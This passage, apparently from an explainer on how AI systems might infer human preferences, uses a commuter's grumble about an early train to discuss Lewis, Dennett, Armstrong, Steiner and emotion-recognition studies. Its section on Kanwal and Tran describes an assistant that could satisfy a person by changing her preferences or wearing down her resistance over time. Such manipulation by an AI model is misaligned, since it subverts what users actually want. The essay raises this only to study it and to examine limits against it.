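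The comparison gives him less support than he needs, because the uncertainty that remains with many particles is tiny, while the two accounts of the singer may differ a great deal. Two accounts of Nora may also differ a great deal if one treats her morning misery as a distortion and the other treats it as part of what she cares about. If her beliefs about what she wants settled over the years, and in the same place whatever order her experiences came in, that would be good evidence for Wentworth and Lorell's view, but Byrnes doubts whether they would.

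### Preferences as part of the system

Kanwal and Tran try to model the instability. They start from the claims that preferences come in layers, that they change, and that people construct them through interaction. The layers are short-term wants, practical goals, longer commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. Nora might want to stay in bed, aim to reach her meeting with time to spare, see herself as someone who is never late, and value consideration for her colleagues. Her grumble could come from the first layer and her acceptance from the other three. This is another way both signals could be sincere, but it leaves open which layer should prevail.

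In most methods for learning preferences, the reward function stays fixed and outside the system. Kanwal and Tran make the person's preferences, θ, one of the things that the system can alter, along with the state of the world, *x*, and the person's beliefs about it, *b*. The model specifies the probability

P(next *x*, next θ, next *b* | *x*, θ, *b*, *a*, *m*)

where *a* is what the AI system does and *m* is how it presents options and asks for answers. When Nora's assistant books the seven, that is *a*. Making the change the default, and telling her at bedtime, belong to *m*. Either might affect which trains she wants next month. On this model, her assistant never simply measures a preference, because the measuring is one of the things that shape it.

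Nor can it aim only to satisfy her preferences, since one way to do that is to change them into something easier to satisfy. Kanwal and Tran therefore add limits on how the system may influence her. One of them adds up the disagreement between her layers over time and sets a ceiling on the total:

the sum, over all times *t*, of γ*ᵗ* × disagreement between layers at *t* ≤ tolerance

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can give later conflict less weight. Another limit applies to how strongly she would reject the whole course of events when she looks back at the end.

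Kanwal and Tran only sketch the proposal and report no experiments with it. It also still relies on a hidden quantity, because the system should improve, within its limits, the person's "true experienced well-being", which no one can observe directly and which the system must estimate from her behaviour, feedback and words. Under the proposal, an observer might misjudge how well Nora's life goes rather than which of two trains she prefers, and her grumble is imperfect evidence about either in much the same way.

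Kanwal and Tran apply the backward-looking test using the preferences the person has at the end, so if the assistant had worn down Nora's resistance over a year of early trains, she might look back and approve. Their other limits, including one on manipulation, are meant to prevent this. But to tell whether the assistant had manipulated her or she had simply come to like the mornings, somebody would need to know how firmly she preferred the nine o'clock train at the start.

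## The view that a preference is an interpretation of a person

Some philosophers hold that a preference can be real without being an item in somebody's head. On their view, someone who says that Nora prefers the seven o'clock train is interpreting her by giving an account of her wants and beliefs that makes sense of what she does. Some interpretations are much better than others, but if two make equally good sense of her, there may be no further fact about her that decides between them. This view goes further than the claim that people construct their preferences when asked, because it applies even to preferences that never change.

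### The linguist and the rabbit

The view comes from an argument about translation that W. V. Quine published in *Word and Object* in 1960. Quine imagines a linguist living among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past, and one of them says "gavagai". The word could mean "rabbit", the obvious translation, but it could also mean "attached rabbit parts" or "brief stage in a rabbit's life", because nobody can point at one of these without pointing at the others. Asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one helps only if the linguist has already translated "the same", and a different translation of that phrase can compensate for a different translation of the noun, much as a change in Nora's planner can compensate for a change in her reward function.

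Quine concluded that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still conflict, and that neither would then be the correct one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, it follows that there can never be a single correct way of determining what people mean and believe. Quine compared people who grow up with the same language to bushes trimmed into identical elephants, with twigs that run differently inside each one. Nora, like everyone else, has learned from other people's reactions when to say "great, up at six again", but those reactions may have shaped only the outward pattern of her speech.

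Donald Davidson extended the argument from words to minds. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), he argues that an interpreter who doesn't yet understand a speaker can't know her beliefs in detail either, and so has to work out her beliefs and the meanings of her sentences together. He draws on decision theory, where a person's choice between two bets likewise reflects both her desires and her beliefs. To make a start, the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right about the world and mostly wants sensible things, which philosophers call the principle of charity. Without this assumption, the interpreter could treat the speaker as wrong about everything and give her words any meaning.

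### Complete knowledge of Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines knowing every physical fact about a man named Karl, including the state of each particle in him, his whole history, and what he would have done in other circumstances. This is much more than a policy, because it includes his brain. Lewis asks how these facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means, not how anybody could find out. He assumes that two physically identical Karls could not want different things, so if the physical facts leave one of Karl's desires open, that desire is indeterminate and not merely hidden.

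The link between the physical facts and the desires, for Lewis, is a set of common-sense platitudes about people, which he sorts into six principles. The rationalization principle requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. In the terms of decision theory, he takes the available action with the highest expected utility. The principle of charity requires that he believe and want what we would in his place. Lewis refines this so that Karl need not share our opinions. There must be some set of basic values *V* that yields roughly our desires when we combine it with our beliefs, and roughly Karl's when we combine it with his:

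our desires ≈ *V*(our beliefs)

Karl's desires ≈ *V*(Karl's beliefs)

The approximation allows for upbringing, since Karl may have learned to like raw eel. Under another principle, Karl's beliefs should normally show in what he says, unless he has a special reason to deceive or be secretive. Lewis thought there should be a matching principle for desires, but he did not see quite how to state it. Such a principle would cover evidence like Nora's grumble.

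The principles may rule out fewer interpretations than they seem to. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) consider a theorist who knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs. The theorist may credit the system with any combination of goal and beliefs about its surroundings that would make its behaviour the best way to reach that goal. They prove that every deterministic system has such a description. In the trivial case, the system believes that it cannot succeed if it does anything other than what it does. If the system has no limits on memory or the like, requiring its beliefs to change sensibly over time does not rule out these descriptions, because a description that fits now can be updated to fit later. The update follows Bayes' rule, with the added assumption that the system has not yet reached its goal.

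Rationalization therefore excludes nothing by itself. Adrian Piper goes further in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, objecting that, on one way of understanding Karl's behaviour, anything he did would trivially confirm both rationalization and charity. This seems too strong a claim about charity, because nobody in Nora's place would believe that the universe punishes every departure from her routine, so charity rules out that description of her. The objection succeeds only if interpreters may attribute any difference they like to upbringing, though Lewis's "approximately" does give them considerable freedom to do so.

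### What charity decides about Nora

The principles of charity and rationalization rule out the readings that, by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, behaviour alone cannot exclude. If Nora always acted against her desires, or had none, she would have no good reason for anything she does. If she wanted to leave her umbrella on the platform, she had a reason, but it was a desire that no one else in her place would have. According to Lewis, the principles help define the word "desire", so a state that always steered Nora away from early trains would not be a desire for early trains. The theorem still holds, because this premise comes from the meaning of the word and not from her behaviour.

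Ordinary readings of her remark do not give way so easily.

| Reading | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| She dislikes the earlier train | She means what she says | If one tap would undo the booking, she has little reason to leave it |
| She wants to arrive early and resents the alarm | She has a reason for the remark and for keeping the train | She must value the early arrival more than many people would |
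| She grumbles by habit | Her desires are ordinary | She has no reason for the remark |
| She grumbles for effect | She has a reason for the remark | She is hiding something, perhaps with no need to |
| She has the timetable wrong | Her reaction is sensible, given her belief | Her belief is false |

Details about her circumstances can decide some of these cases. If the railway changed the timetable last week without announcing it, charity supports attributing the error to Nora, because anyone in her place would have made it. If she checked the new timetable an hour ago, charity counts against attributing it to her. When few details are known, the principles conflict. Rationalization favours performance over habit because it requires a reason for the remark, while the presumption against secrecy favours habit. Lewis gives no rule for weighing one principle against another.

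Lewis accepts that several compromises may be equally good when no interpretation fits every principle perfectly, and suggests the confused desires of a compulsive thief as an example. But he refuses to believe that two interpretations could both fit perfectly and still disagree about what Karl wants. His reply to anyone who proved otherwise is that "you will have proved that we have not yet found all the constraints". He rightly calls this a credo rather than an argument. It would be little help to Nora's assistant anyway, because every reading in the table fits imperfectly.

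Code-breaking gives Lewis's optimism some support. A long message in a simple cipher almost never has two sensible solutions, and Claude Shannon showed in the 1940s how improbable a second one is when the key is much shorter than the message. A person's whole life is like a very long message, but a planner that contains Nora's entire policy is like a key as long as the message, which could decode it into anything. The code-breaker must also be able to recognise a sensible solution, and when interpreting people, the only standard available for this is charity.

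In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis conceded that he had stated the problem too individualistically, and that an interpreter should consider Karl together with others of his kind. This surely helps with Nora. If most people who talk as she does about early alarms turn out to be glad of the trip, that is a reason to interpret her the same way, though she could still be an exception.

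### Patterns with exceptions

Daniel Dennett's version of the view starts from three ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, an observer uses physics to predict, for example, where a sliding rock will stop. In the design stance, the observer predicts what an alarm clock will do by assuming that it works as designed. In the intentional stance, the observer treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* summarises Dennett's rule for attributing desires. The observer starts with the desires nearly everybody has, such as survival, comfort and the absence of pain, and adds desires for whatever the agent believes is good for it or a means to its other ends.

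On this view, Nora has a preference if attributing beliefs and desires to her reliably predicts what she does, and the preference belongs to the most predictive interpretation of her. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict human society particle by particle without mentioning what anyone wanted, and he thought they would still be missing something real.

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) explains what "real" means here. Dennett printed several grids of 900 dots with the same program, which made alternating bars of black and white and then scattered different amounts of random noise over them. Sending a grid dot by dot takes 900 bits. Describing the bars and listing the dots that break the pattern takes fewer, unless there is so much noise that the list of exceptions cancels the saving. Dennett's rule is that a pattern exists if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot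 version, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which nobody could find by cutting an object open but which belong in science because they are useful. He contrasts them with the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless.

In an invented example, Nora has made 200 train bookings, and listing whether she kept each one takes 200 bits. One observer holds that she prefers to arrive early for meetings and keeps a booking when the train gets her there with time to spare. Another holds that she has no preference between trains but likes to leave arrangements alone, except after a bad night. Both rules have exceptions, and identifying each exception among the 200 bookings takes about 8 bits.

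| | Bits for the rule | Exceptions | Bits for the exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers to arrive early | 40 | 10 | 80 | 120 |
| Likes to leave arrangements alone | 24 | 12 | 96 | 120 |

Both descriptions are 80 bits shorter than the plain list, so by Dennett's criterion both patterns are real. If no booking is an exception to both observers' rules, the observers disagree about 22 bookings. The first observer is right about 12 of these and the second about 10, and each can attribute their own errors to noise.

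Dennett argues that a tie like this could last forever. He imagines Brown and Jones interpreting a woman named Ella. They agree about most of what she will do, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones does not. If she does, Jones can treat his failed prediction as noise, just as Brown did after wrongly predicting what she would order for dinner. If both interpretations keep predicting her behavior compactly and well, no deeper fact makes one of them the true account of her mind. Dennett also mentions a case in which two people agree exactly about what a machine will do and disagree only about which of its actions are errors. Two observers of Nora could likewise agree that she will grumble and keep the train, but disagree about which of the two is the mistake.

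Dennett thinks an interpretation is simply wrong if it keeps needing new fantasies to support it. Someone might claim that Ella didn't mean to fire the gun and had taken the bullets for chocolates in foil, but they would soon need another fantasy to explain the first. His rule explains why most people reject an interpretation of Nora that adds quirks to fit every new test. Each quirk makes the account of her longer, so it saves less over a full description of what she does.

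The rule also counts against the interpretation that Nora wanted everything she did, because calling her behaviour a desire makes the description a few bits longer without shortening any other part of it. The interpretation that reverses both her reward function and her planner is harder to fault, because its reward function is as useful for predicting her behaviour as the ordinary one.

It is uncertain how often rival interpretations fit a real person equally well. Dennett elsewhere called such rivals "most improbable". He thought the more ways a thing has of sensing and acting on the world, the fewer interpretations fit it. A thermostat that registers "too hot" would register "too full" equally well if an engineer wired it to a water tank, but no one could rewire a person so easily.

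Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, applies the point to a frog that snaps at a small metal ball flying past. The frog might be after a fly, or food, or any small dark moving thing. If the frog snaps only when an infrared sense also responds, "small dark moving thing" no longer explains its behaviour, because the thing must also be warm. Each further sense rules out more interpretations, until the interpretation is, in Dennett's words, "practically (but never in principle)" unique. Nora's grumble by itself is ambiguous in the same way as the simplest frog's snap. Giving her a button to reverse the booking, or a fast train with a later alarm, works like an extra sense, because fewer interpretations fit all her responses.

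### A stance for predicting and a stance for satisfying

Armstrong takes up Dennett's idea and reaches a more sceptical conclusion. His preference stance treats something as having preferences without assuming that it pursues them rationally. This resembles the intentional stance in form, since Dennett's observer also separates what an agent wants from how well it reasons, and can allow for biases. But people take the intentional stance to predict what an agent will do, and they can check the prediction. They take the preference stance to find out what would satisfy the agent, and the 2018 theorem implies that predicting the agent's behaviour well does not show that they have succeeded.

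An assistant could predict what Nora will do without inferring what she prefers. It could use a model of her nerves and muscles that contained no preferences to predict that she will keep the seven o'clock train and complain about it.

The two jobs feel like one to people, and Armstrong suspects this is because people's goals, their sense of their own rationality and their way of predicting others evolved together. Reusing one set of mental machinery was apparently easier than evolving two. When Nora's sister imagines being Nora, she predicts what Nora will do and infers what Nora wants at the same time. Armstrong insists that this ease reflects how the sister's mind works. A Norse farmer found "Thor is angry" a simple explanation of thunder because he could imagine anger, though a full description of an angry god is far more complicated than the equations of electromagnetism. An observer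 without human empathy would find it simpler to suppose that people are fully rational. A superintelligent system that predicted human behaviour perfectly could reach the same conclusion, and Armstrong holds that it "would not be wrong".

The evolutionary story is plausible, but he offers no evidence for it, and his conclusion goes beyond it. The story explains why people find one description of Nora natural, but a description people find natural can also be true.

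### Liking and the thermometer

Armstrong wrote the essay in reply to a reader called Veedrac, and the two continued the argument below it. Veedrac accepted that simplicity cannot distinguish a planner and reward function from their mirror image. But Veedrac objected that Armstrong had not shown that simplicity cannot distinguish a physical person who competently pursues a good outcome from one who pursues a bad outcome and reliably fails.

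In a comment on Armstrong's essay, Veedrac distinguished preferences from the functions that represent them. Veedrac prefers a happy and meaningful life to one of pure agony, and thought that anyone who denied this would be factually wrong. But Veedrac agreed that many different functions, each assigning numbers to outcomes, can fit the same person. Temperature scales are similar. One scale can give hotter things larger numbers and another, equally simple, can give them smaller ones, so nobody can reliably heat a room by maximizing the number on an unfamiliar scale. Some things are still hotter than others, whichever scale is used. A scale is a model, and the existence of many models does not make what they measure subjective. The right aim would therefore be to satisfy the person's actual preferences, whatever function represents them.

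Veedrac also reversed the example of Thor, arguing that an angry god is an extravagant hypothesis until someone sees him in the sky throwing lightning, and after that it is the only reasonable one. Similarly, people are not programs picked at random, and an observer who treats them as if they were will struggle to tell their behaviour from its opposite. According to Veedrac, anyone who wants to apply Armstrong's result to real people must explain how it applies to physical things as well as to mathematical functions. They must also explain why people seem to know which mental states are good and which are bad, since this suggests that there is something objective to know. Veedrac found it hard to believe in a world where people thought that the feeling of suffering was good and the feeling of happiness bad.

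Armstrong answered that a generic outside observer would not describe people as having any specific set of preferences in an objective sense. He thought it was enough that people have preferences in a subjective sense, which they can define to some extent through empathy and self-reflection. Human beings need fewer assumptions to attribute realistic preferences to a person than to treat that person as fully rational, but this is not true of other agents, including AI systems. Although a system could make its predictions by other means, developers would have to put something like human empathy into it to make it separate people's wants from their failings as people do.

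Veedrac wondered whether the two had been misunderstanding each other because their views were so far apart. To test this, Veedrac asked whether a superintelligent outside observer that fully understood feelings would still not regard people as having preferences, in the everyday sense of liking one thing more than another. Veedrac thought that the everyday claim needed only an emotional state and an inner attitude, and that these exist objectively. The thread ends without a reply from Armstrong.

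Veedrac's thermometer is a good answer to the mirror image. Anders Celsius's original 1742 scale put boiling water at 0 and freezing water at 100, but nobody who used it thought that ice was hot. Someone who wanted a warmer room and simply raised the number would have made the room colder. If the reversed reading of Nora is the ordinary reading on an upside-down scale, then engineers should never take a reward function out of its pair and maximise it, but we have no new reason to doubt that she has preferences.

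The thermometer analogy is much weaker when interpretations differ in more than their scale. Davidson had used the same comparison, noting that 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius are the same temperature, and Dennett had called it flawed. Brown and Jones would bet differently on what Ella does next, while people who report the same temperature in different units would have no such disagreement. Similarly, saying that Nora dislikes the train and saying that she grumbles out of habit are not the same claim in different units.

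The remaining argument appeals to feeling, and it is persuasive about agony. An account on which people in agony are getting what they like is wrong about something, however well it predicts them. But Nora's choice between trains is different. She may feel dread at the alarm and satisfaction at arriving early, and even if both feelings are objective, they may not add up to her liking one train more. Veedrac's test also assumes an observer who completely understands feelings, which is close to what Armstrong says developers would have to put in.

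None of this refutes Armstrong's point that a stranger guided by prediction and simplicity would not arrive at human descriptions of people, which matters to anyone building a machine in the stranger's position. But those descriptions may still state facts. Dennett observes that creatures with different senses or interests would miss patterns that people see, and people would miss patterns that those creatures see, even though all of the patterns exist.

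### Competent preferences

Charlie Steiner, who also writes about how AI systems could learn human values, tries to say how real a preference is without deciding whether it exists in the head. He calls a preference competent to the degree that treating a person as an agent with that preference helps predict her behavior across a wide range of contexts, especially those she is likely to face. In his example, a preference for two bananas over one is competent if it helps predict what someone does at different times and in different situations. It is less competent if her answer changes with the wording of the question or the order in which she heard the arguments, or if it fits badly with everything else she seems to want.

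One way to measure this, he suggests, is

competence = bits of predictive usefulness − bits of model complexity

In Nora's invented record, the preference for arriving early saves 120 bits and uses 40, and the liking for leaving arrangements alone saves 104 and uses 24. Both score 80, so they tie as patterns and also in competence. Steiner compares such preferences to the ideal gas law, which is a useful regularity within certain limits but not fundamental physics.

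A person can have a competent preference that she never satisfies. Someone who has only had one banana at a time can competently prefer two, if that preference explains how she has reacted to getting one. Nora may similarly have a competent preference for sleeping late, though she has got up at six for years. How competent a preference is also doesn't determine how important it is. Nora might always choose a window seat but be unable to say whether she wants to stay in her job, and the job would still matter more.

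Competent preferences can conflict, as when someone wants bacon and also wants to stay slim. When almost all the evidence points one way, Steiner calls the preference one-sided. He describes trainers who rewarded dolphins for each piece of rubbish they brought out of a pool. The dolphins learned to hoard rubbish and tear it into smaller pieces. We can predict the trainers' behaviour far better by supposing that they wanted a clean pool than by supposing that they wanted a pool full of fragments. Nora's wish to be at her sister's wedding is one-sided, but her preference between the seven and the nine may not be.

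The measure depends on which models count as models of an agent, and Steiner admits that this part of his account is incomplete. A model has to include, for example, what a person could have done instead. It is physically possible for Nora to make the movements that would produce a cure for cancer, but nobody should infer from her not making them that she is in favour of cancer.

### The reluctant addict

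Steiner's example of a reluctant addict shows how much the choice of model can matter. The addict injects heroin, sincerely swears that he will stop, and injects it again. Two models fit all of these facts. In one, the craving is part of the agent, who wants heroin and is good at getting it. In the other, the craving is something that happens to the agent, who doesn't want heroin but keeps failing to free himself of the craving.

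A description based on his craving may better predict what he will do tonight, while one based on his reluctance may better predict whether he will join a clinic on Monday or ask a friend to hold his money. Both could therefore be competent preferences, over different lengths of time. An assistant trying to satisfy him would have to choose between the dealer and the clinic, and even with more records of his behaviour, it might never be able to tell which to choose.

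Nora's horror of the alarm presents the same problem on a smaller scale. Most people would hesitate over Nora, but they would say that the addict's craving is not what he really wants, and many addicts would agree. Steiner treats such judgements as preferences too. When people class some of their own behaviour as bias or addiction, they express what he calls a meta-preference, a preference about how others should interpret them.

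### Being interpreted as one would wish

If there is a choice in how to model a person, it seems right to give her a say in it. Steiner argues that an AI system should model people the way they want to be modelled, which it has to learn by interacting with them. He uses this idea to rework Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once someone optimises for it.

The difficulty is that Nora's wishes about interpretation are also wishes, and the assistant has to interpret her to discover them. Let *m* be a way of modelling her and *W*(*m*) the way she wants to be modelled, according to *m*. The assistant can look for a method that endorses itself, so that

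*W*(*m*) = *m*

There may be no such method, or there may be several. Suppose the assistant starts by trusting what Nora says when she is calm. She calmly tells it to listen to her words and ignore her sleepy fumbling with the phone, so the method confirms itself. Suppose instead that it starts by trusting what she does. She skips its questions and overrides it whenever it quotes her own words back at her, which suggests that she wants it to go by her actions, so this method also confirms itself. The two methods may then give different answers about the train. If the assistant asked her to choose between them, it would have to decide whether to believe her answer or watch what she did next.

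Circles of this kind are common in ordinary reasoning. Petersen discusses a similar one, in which a person's beliefs help to specify their final goals, while those goals govern the search for beliefs. Someone who can't reach the grapes may look for a ladder or stop wanting grapes, depending on what else they think. He suggests that an agent should look for overall coherence, as a couple does when planning wedding tables where any guest could still be moved. This makes the circularity acceptable, and for many questions it may be enough. But a guest list can allow two equally good seating plans, and there may likewise be more than one coherent interpretation of Nora.

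### How much of this is a matter of fact

The strongest claim is that there is no fact about what anyone prefers. If so, Nora's assistant could be unhelpful or unpopular, but never mistaken about what she prefers. Armstrong's statement that preferences are not facts about the world sounds like this claim, but he told Veedrac something milder, that people have preferences in a sense they can partly define for themselves. The case of agony counts heavily against the stronger claim.

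A more defensible claim is that a preference is a fact relative to a way of modelling people. This is roughly the position of Steiner, and of Armstrong in his longer explanations. Similarly, Nora's train moves at one speed relative to the platform and at another relative to a train on the next track, and once someone has chosen what to measure from, the answer can be right or wrong. There is no physical reason to favour the platform, but there does seem to be a reason to favour the human way of modelling people, because Nora applies it to herself and expects it from others. However, humans do not all apply it alike, as the differences between American and Indian explanations of the same behaviour suggest.

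The remaining claim is that preferences are partly determinate. A statement about what Nora prefers is true if every acceptable interpretation of her agrees with it, and false if every one of them rejects it. If acceptable interpretations disagree, it is neither true nor false. In the same way, some men are plainly bald although nobody can say how many hairs mark the boundary. Dennett held a view of this kind. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* reports that he thought there is sometimes no fact about exactly what a person believes or desires, but that when and why this happens is an objective matter.

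This last claim fits the arguments best. It is consistent with Veedrac's view of agony, and it allows for ties like the one between Brown and Jones. It still needs a standard for which interpretations are acceptable, and Lewis's principles, Dennett's count of bits and Steiner's meta-preferences would sometimes allow different ones. Any standard the assistant uses will involve a normative assumption.

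Partial determinacy also doesn't settle whether Nora's grumble has one correct interpretation. If she kept whichever train was already booked, complained about both, and gave equally good reasons for each when asked, two observers who disagreed about which she preferred might have nothing left to find out. But if she kept the seven o'clock train however the notice was worded, and went back to it whenever the assistant moved her to the nine, an observer who still took the grumble as dislike of the train would almost certainly be wrong.

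## How reliably people and machines can tell pleasure from displeasure

An observer who has defined preference must still start from Nora's reaction, and can misread it. Suppose her sister and a fellow passenger both hear her say "great, up at six again" and think she is annoyed. They could both be wrong about her mood. If Nora says that evening that she was annoyed, their judgment also matches her own report. Her report matches her preference as well if she would rather have had the nine o'clock train, but she can be truly annoyed by a train she would choose again.

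Researchers can easily measure how much observers agree, because they need only pictures and people to look at them. Asking the person in the picture what she felt is harder, and finding out what she preferred is harder still.

### Winners and losers on the tennis court

Tennis players often react strongly when they win or lose an important point, and the score shows which of them has reason to be pleased. In *Body cues, not facial expressions, discriminate between intense positive and negative emotions*, Aviezer, Trope and Todorov (2012) showed people photographs of professionals at such moments and asked them to rate each player's expression from negative to positive. According to Princeton University's *Don't read my lips!* (2013), one group of 15 saw only the face, another only the body, and a third saw both. People who saw the body, with or without the face, could tell winners from losers.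 People who saw only the face could not, and rated winners and losers as equally negative.

Most people were unaware of how much they needed the body. Of those who saw the whole picture, 53% said they had relied on the face. The researchers described the pictures to a separate group without showing them, and 80% of that group said they would judge by the face alone. Nobody chose the body alone. When the researchers put a face from a victory on a body from a defeat, or the reverse, people usually reported the emotion that belonged to the body, and even saw it in the face. Nora's sister might likewise be sure she saw annoyance in Nora's face when she had really inferred it from Nora's slumped shoulders.

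The faces did contain some information about who had won. For *Thrill of Victory or Agony of Defeat?* (Aviezer, Messinger and colleagues, 2015), trained coders checked the same 176 photographs, half of winners and half of losers, for four facial movements. Winners smiled more often (27.3% against 10.2%) and more often had their mouths stretched open (53.4% against 31.8%). They also lowered their brows slightly more often, though a lowered brow is supposed to be a sign of displeasure and the difference could easily be chance. A statistical rule using smiles and open mouths sorted 65.3% of the faces correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The rule would probably do somewhat worse on new photographs, since the researchers seem to have tested it on the ones they used to derive it.

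Aviezer and colleagues then tried to help people use this information. They told 25 people, correctly, that the more expressive faces were more likely to belong to winners. They told another 25 the opposite, and gave another 25 no hint. None of the three groups could tell winners from losers. Yet the groups given the true and false hints gave individual faces almost the same average ratings, with a correlation of 0.95 for winners and 0.93 for losers (1 would be a perfect match).

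Averaging over 25 people hides individual differences, so any two raters will have agreed less closely than this. The groups still agreed about which faces looked happier, but they could not tell who had won. An engineer might take such high agreement as a sign of good data and train a machine on the ratings, and the machine would then make the same mistake.

People tell pleasure from displeasure better when they have something to compare a face with. In *Can Perceivers Differentiate Intense Facial Expressions?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed a winner and a loser side by side to 36 students, who picked out the winner 62.3% of the time and the loser 63.2% of the time. When 45 other people rated the same intense faces one at a time, they gave winners and losers nearly identical scores. The assistant could make a similar comparison if it had heard Nora react to other bookings.

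Huang and colleagues also tested milder expressions, which the players had shown within a second of an intense one, and accuracy rose to 83%. That figure is partly due to selection, because the researchers had chosen faces with movements typical of pleasure or displeasure. Still, moderate feelings are plausibly easier to read. Todorov compares an extreme expression to music played so loud that the speakers distort it, and Nora's remark about the alarm is far less intense than that.

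### What the players said they felt

The score is only a stand-in for what a player feels. In *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions*, Fritsch, Fiedler and colleagues (2024) filmed 20 people in competitive matches and, usually the next day, showed them a selection of their own rallies. For each rally they could remember, the players reported what they had felt just after it and what they could see in their own behaviour.

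| | Felt something positive | Felt something negative | Felt neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 335 won points | 294 | 11 | 30 |
| After 357 lost points | 4 | 318 | 35 |

If every player wanted to win every point, the reported feeling matched the player's preference in 612 of the 692 rallies (88%) and was the opposite of it in 15 (about 2%). This is encouraging for inferring preferences from feelings, but a point has only one outcome that matters, whereas Nora's early train means both arriving on time and a six o'clock alarm. The players had also just seen who won the rally, and may have inferred their feelings from the result.

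The participants' behaviour showed less than they felt. On the film, they saw no sign of their feelings in 121 of the 294 cases where winning had pleased them (41%) and 77 of the 318 cases where losing had upset them (24%). When they did see an expression, it nearly always matched the feeling. They had felt good in 173 of the 176 cases where they looked pleased after winning, and bad in 240 of the 241 cases where they looked displeased after losing.

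A visible reaction was therefore good evidence that a player felt something, but the lack of one was poor evidence that the player felt nothing. The players also showed displeasure more readily than pleasure. If Nora does the same, an assistant that relies only on her reactions will learn about more of the trains she dislikes than of the trains she likes.

No player reported feeling pleased while looking displeased, but this is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that people hide pleasure behind complaints. Fritsch and colleagues defined a negative expression as behaviour showing that something unpleasant had happened. A player who roared with a furious face after a brilliant shot, knowing it had won the point, would presumably have called the roar positive. Players also judged both their own feelings and their own expressions, which makes a match more likely.

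Two sports students then judged most of the same rallies from the film. They disagreed about whether the player showed a positive expression after about a fifth of the won points, and a negative one after slightly more than a fifth of the lost points. Their judgements did follow the players' reports. After a won point, each extra step on a seven-point scale of how strongly a player had felt roughly doubled the odds that both students saw a positive expression. But the researchers had told the students who won each point. The study is therefore evidence that observers who know who won can often see that somebody feels strongly, but it gives little evidence about whether they could tell a good feeling from a bad one without knowing.

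### Tears of joy

People sometimes express a strong feeling in a way that normally goes with its opposite, as when an athlete weeps on receiving a gold medal. Psychologists call these expressions dimorphous. Oriana Aragón and colleagues studied them in 2015 using pictures of babies and young animals. *It's so Cute I Could Crush It!* describes their online survey, in which people who felt more overwhelmed by positive feelings also reported a stronger urge to squeeze or bite what they saw, without wanting to hurt it. Aragón and colleagues also found that people who respond this way in one kind of situation tend to do so in others. An observer could therefore learn that a particular person expresses pleasure this way and interpret her next reaction accordingly.

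Their explanation is that the opposite expression brings an unmanageable feeling back under control. *Tears of Joy as an Emotional Expression of the Meaning of Life* also discusses this idea. The evidence for it is preliminary, and it would not help much with Nora. A seat on the seven o'clock train is unlikely to have overwhelmed her with joy, so if she is pleased and grumbling, the grumbling more likely has another cause.

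Observers usually interpret dimorphous expressions correctly when they know the situation. *Anger and Sadness Expressions Situated in Both Positive and Negative Contexts* reviews experiments with photographs of real events, trained actors, videos and written stories. In positive settings, most observers took an angry or sad expression to mean a mainly positive experience. Their interpretation matched the reports of people who had made such expressions themselves or who recalled times when they had.

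These observers can interpret tears because everybody knows that a gold medal is good news. Nobody has told the assistant whether the seven o'clock train is good news for Nora. It was trying to infer that from her grumble, but it would already need to know the answer to interpret the grumble the same way.

### How much a scowl is worth

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence that particular facial expressions signal particular emotions. They concluded that people scowl when angry only about three times in ten, though this is more often than chance would predict, and that they also scowl when they are not angry, such as when concentrating. A scowl is evidence of anger only if people scowl more often when they are angry than when they are not.

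Later experiments support the view that expressions vary a great deal. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* (2021), researchers analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency, and people judged the faces differently once they knew the scenario. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020) reports two studies in northern Tanzania that found little evidence that people everywhere see the same emotions in the same faces. Neither paper settles how well a face reveals a feeling, because the actors were posing and the Hadza were judging other people's faces.

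Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner replied to the review in *Mapping the Passions* (2019), arguing that the long dispute over six basic emotions and their standard facial expressions had missed most of what people express. They said observers can distinguish dozens of emotions, including blends, from faces, voices and postures together. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) gives this view some large-scale support. It analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions from North America, Europe and Japan, and found 12 dimensions of facial expression that differentiate emotional experiences. A pattern found across that many videos may still be weak evidence about one person on a particular occasion.

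The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since both would expect an observer to do badly with a single face shown without its surroundings. Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, similarly criticise the attention given to fixed facial expressions, because real faces keep moving and the body moves with them. On any of these accounts, Nora's sister has a large advantage over someone who has only a photograph of Nora reading the notice.

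### Complaints with no dissatisfaction behind them

The assistant relies mostly on Nora's words, but people complain for reasons other than dissatisfaction. Robin Kowalski's review *Complaints and Complaining* (1996) defines complaining as expressing dissatisfaction, whether or not the person feels any, to vent emotion or achieve some other goal. A diner might send back a good wine to look like an expert. Kowalski also separates the threshold for becoming dissatisfied from the threshold for complaining. Two people who mind an early alarm equally may therefore complain about it at very different rates.

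Some complaints are a way of being friendly. In the early 1990s, the linguist Diana Boxer studied everyday conversations in which people complained to someone who was not to blame for the problem. She found that listeners often commiserated, and that complaining together could create a bond even between strangers. "Great, up at six again," said to someone on a station platform, could be a complaint of this kind.

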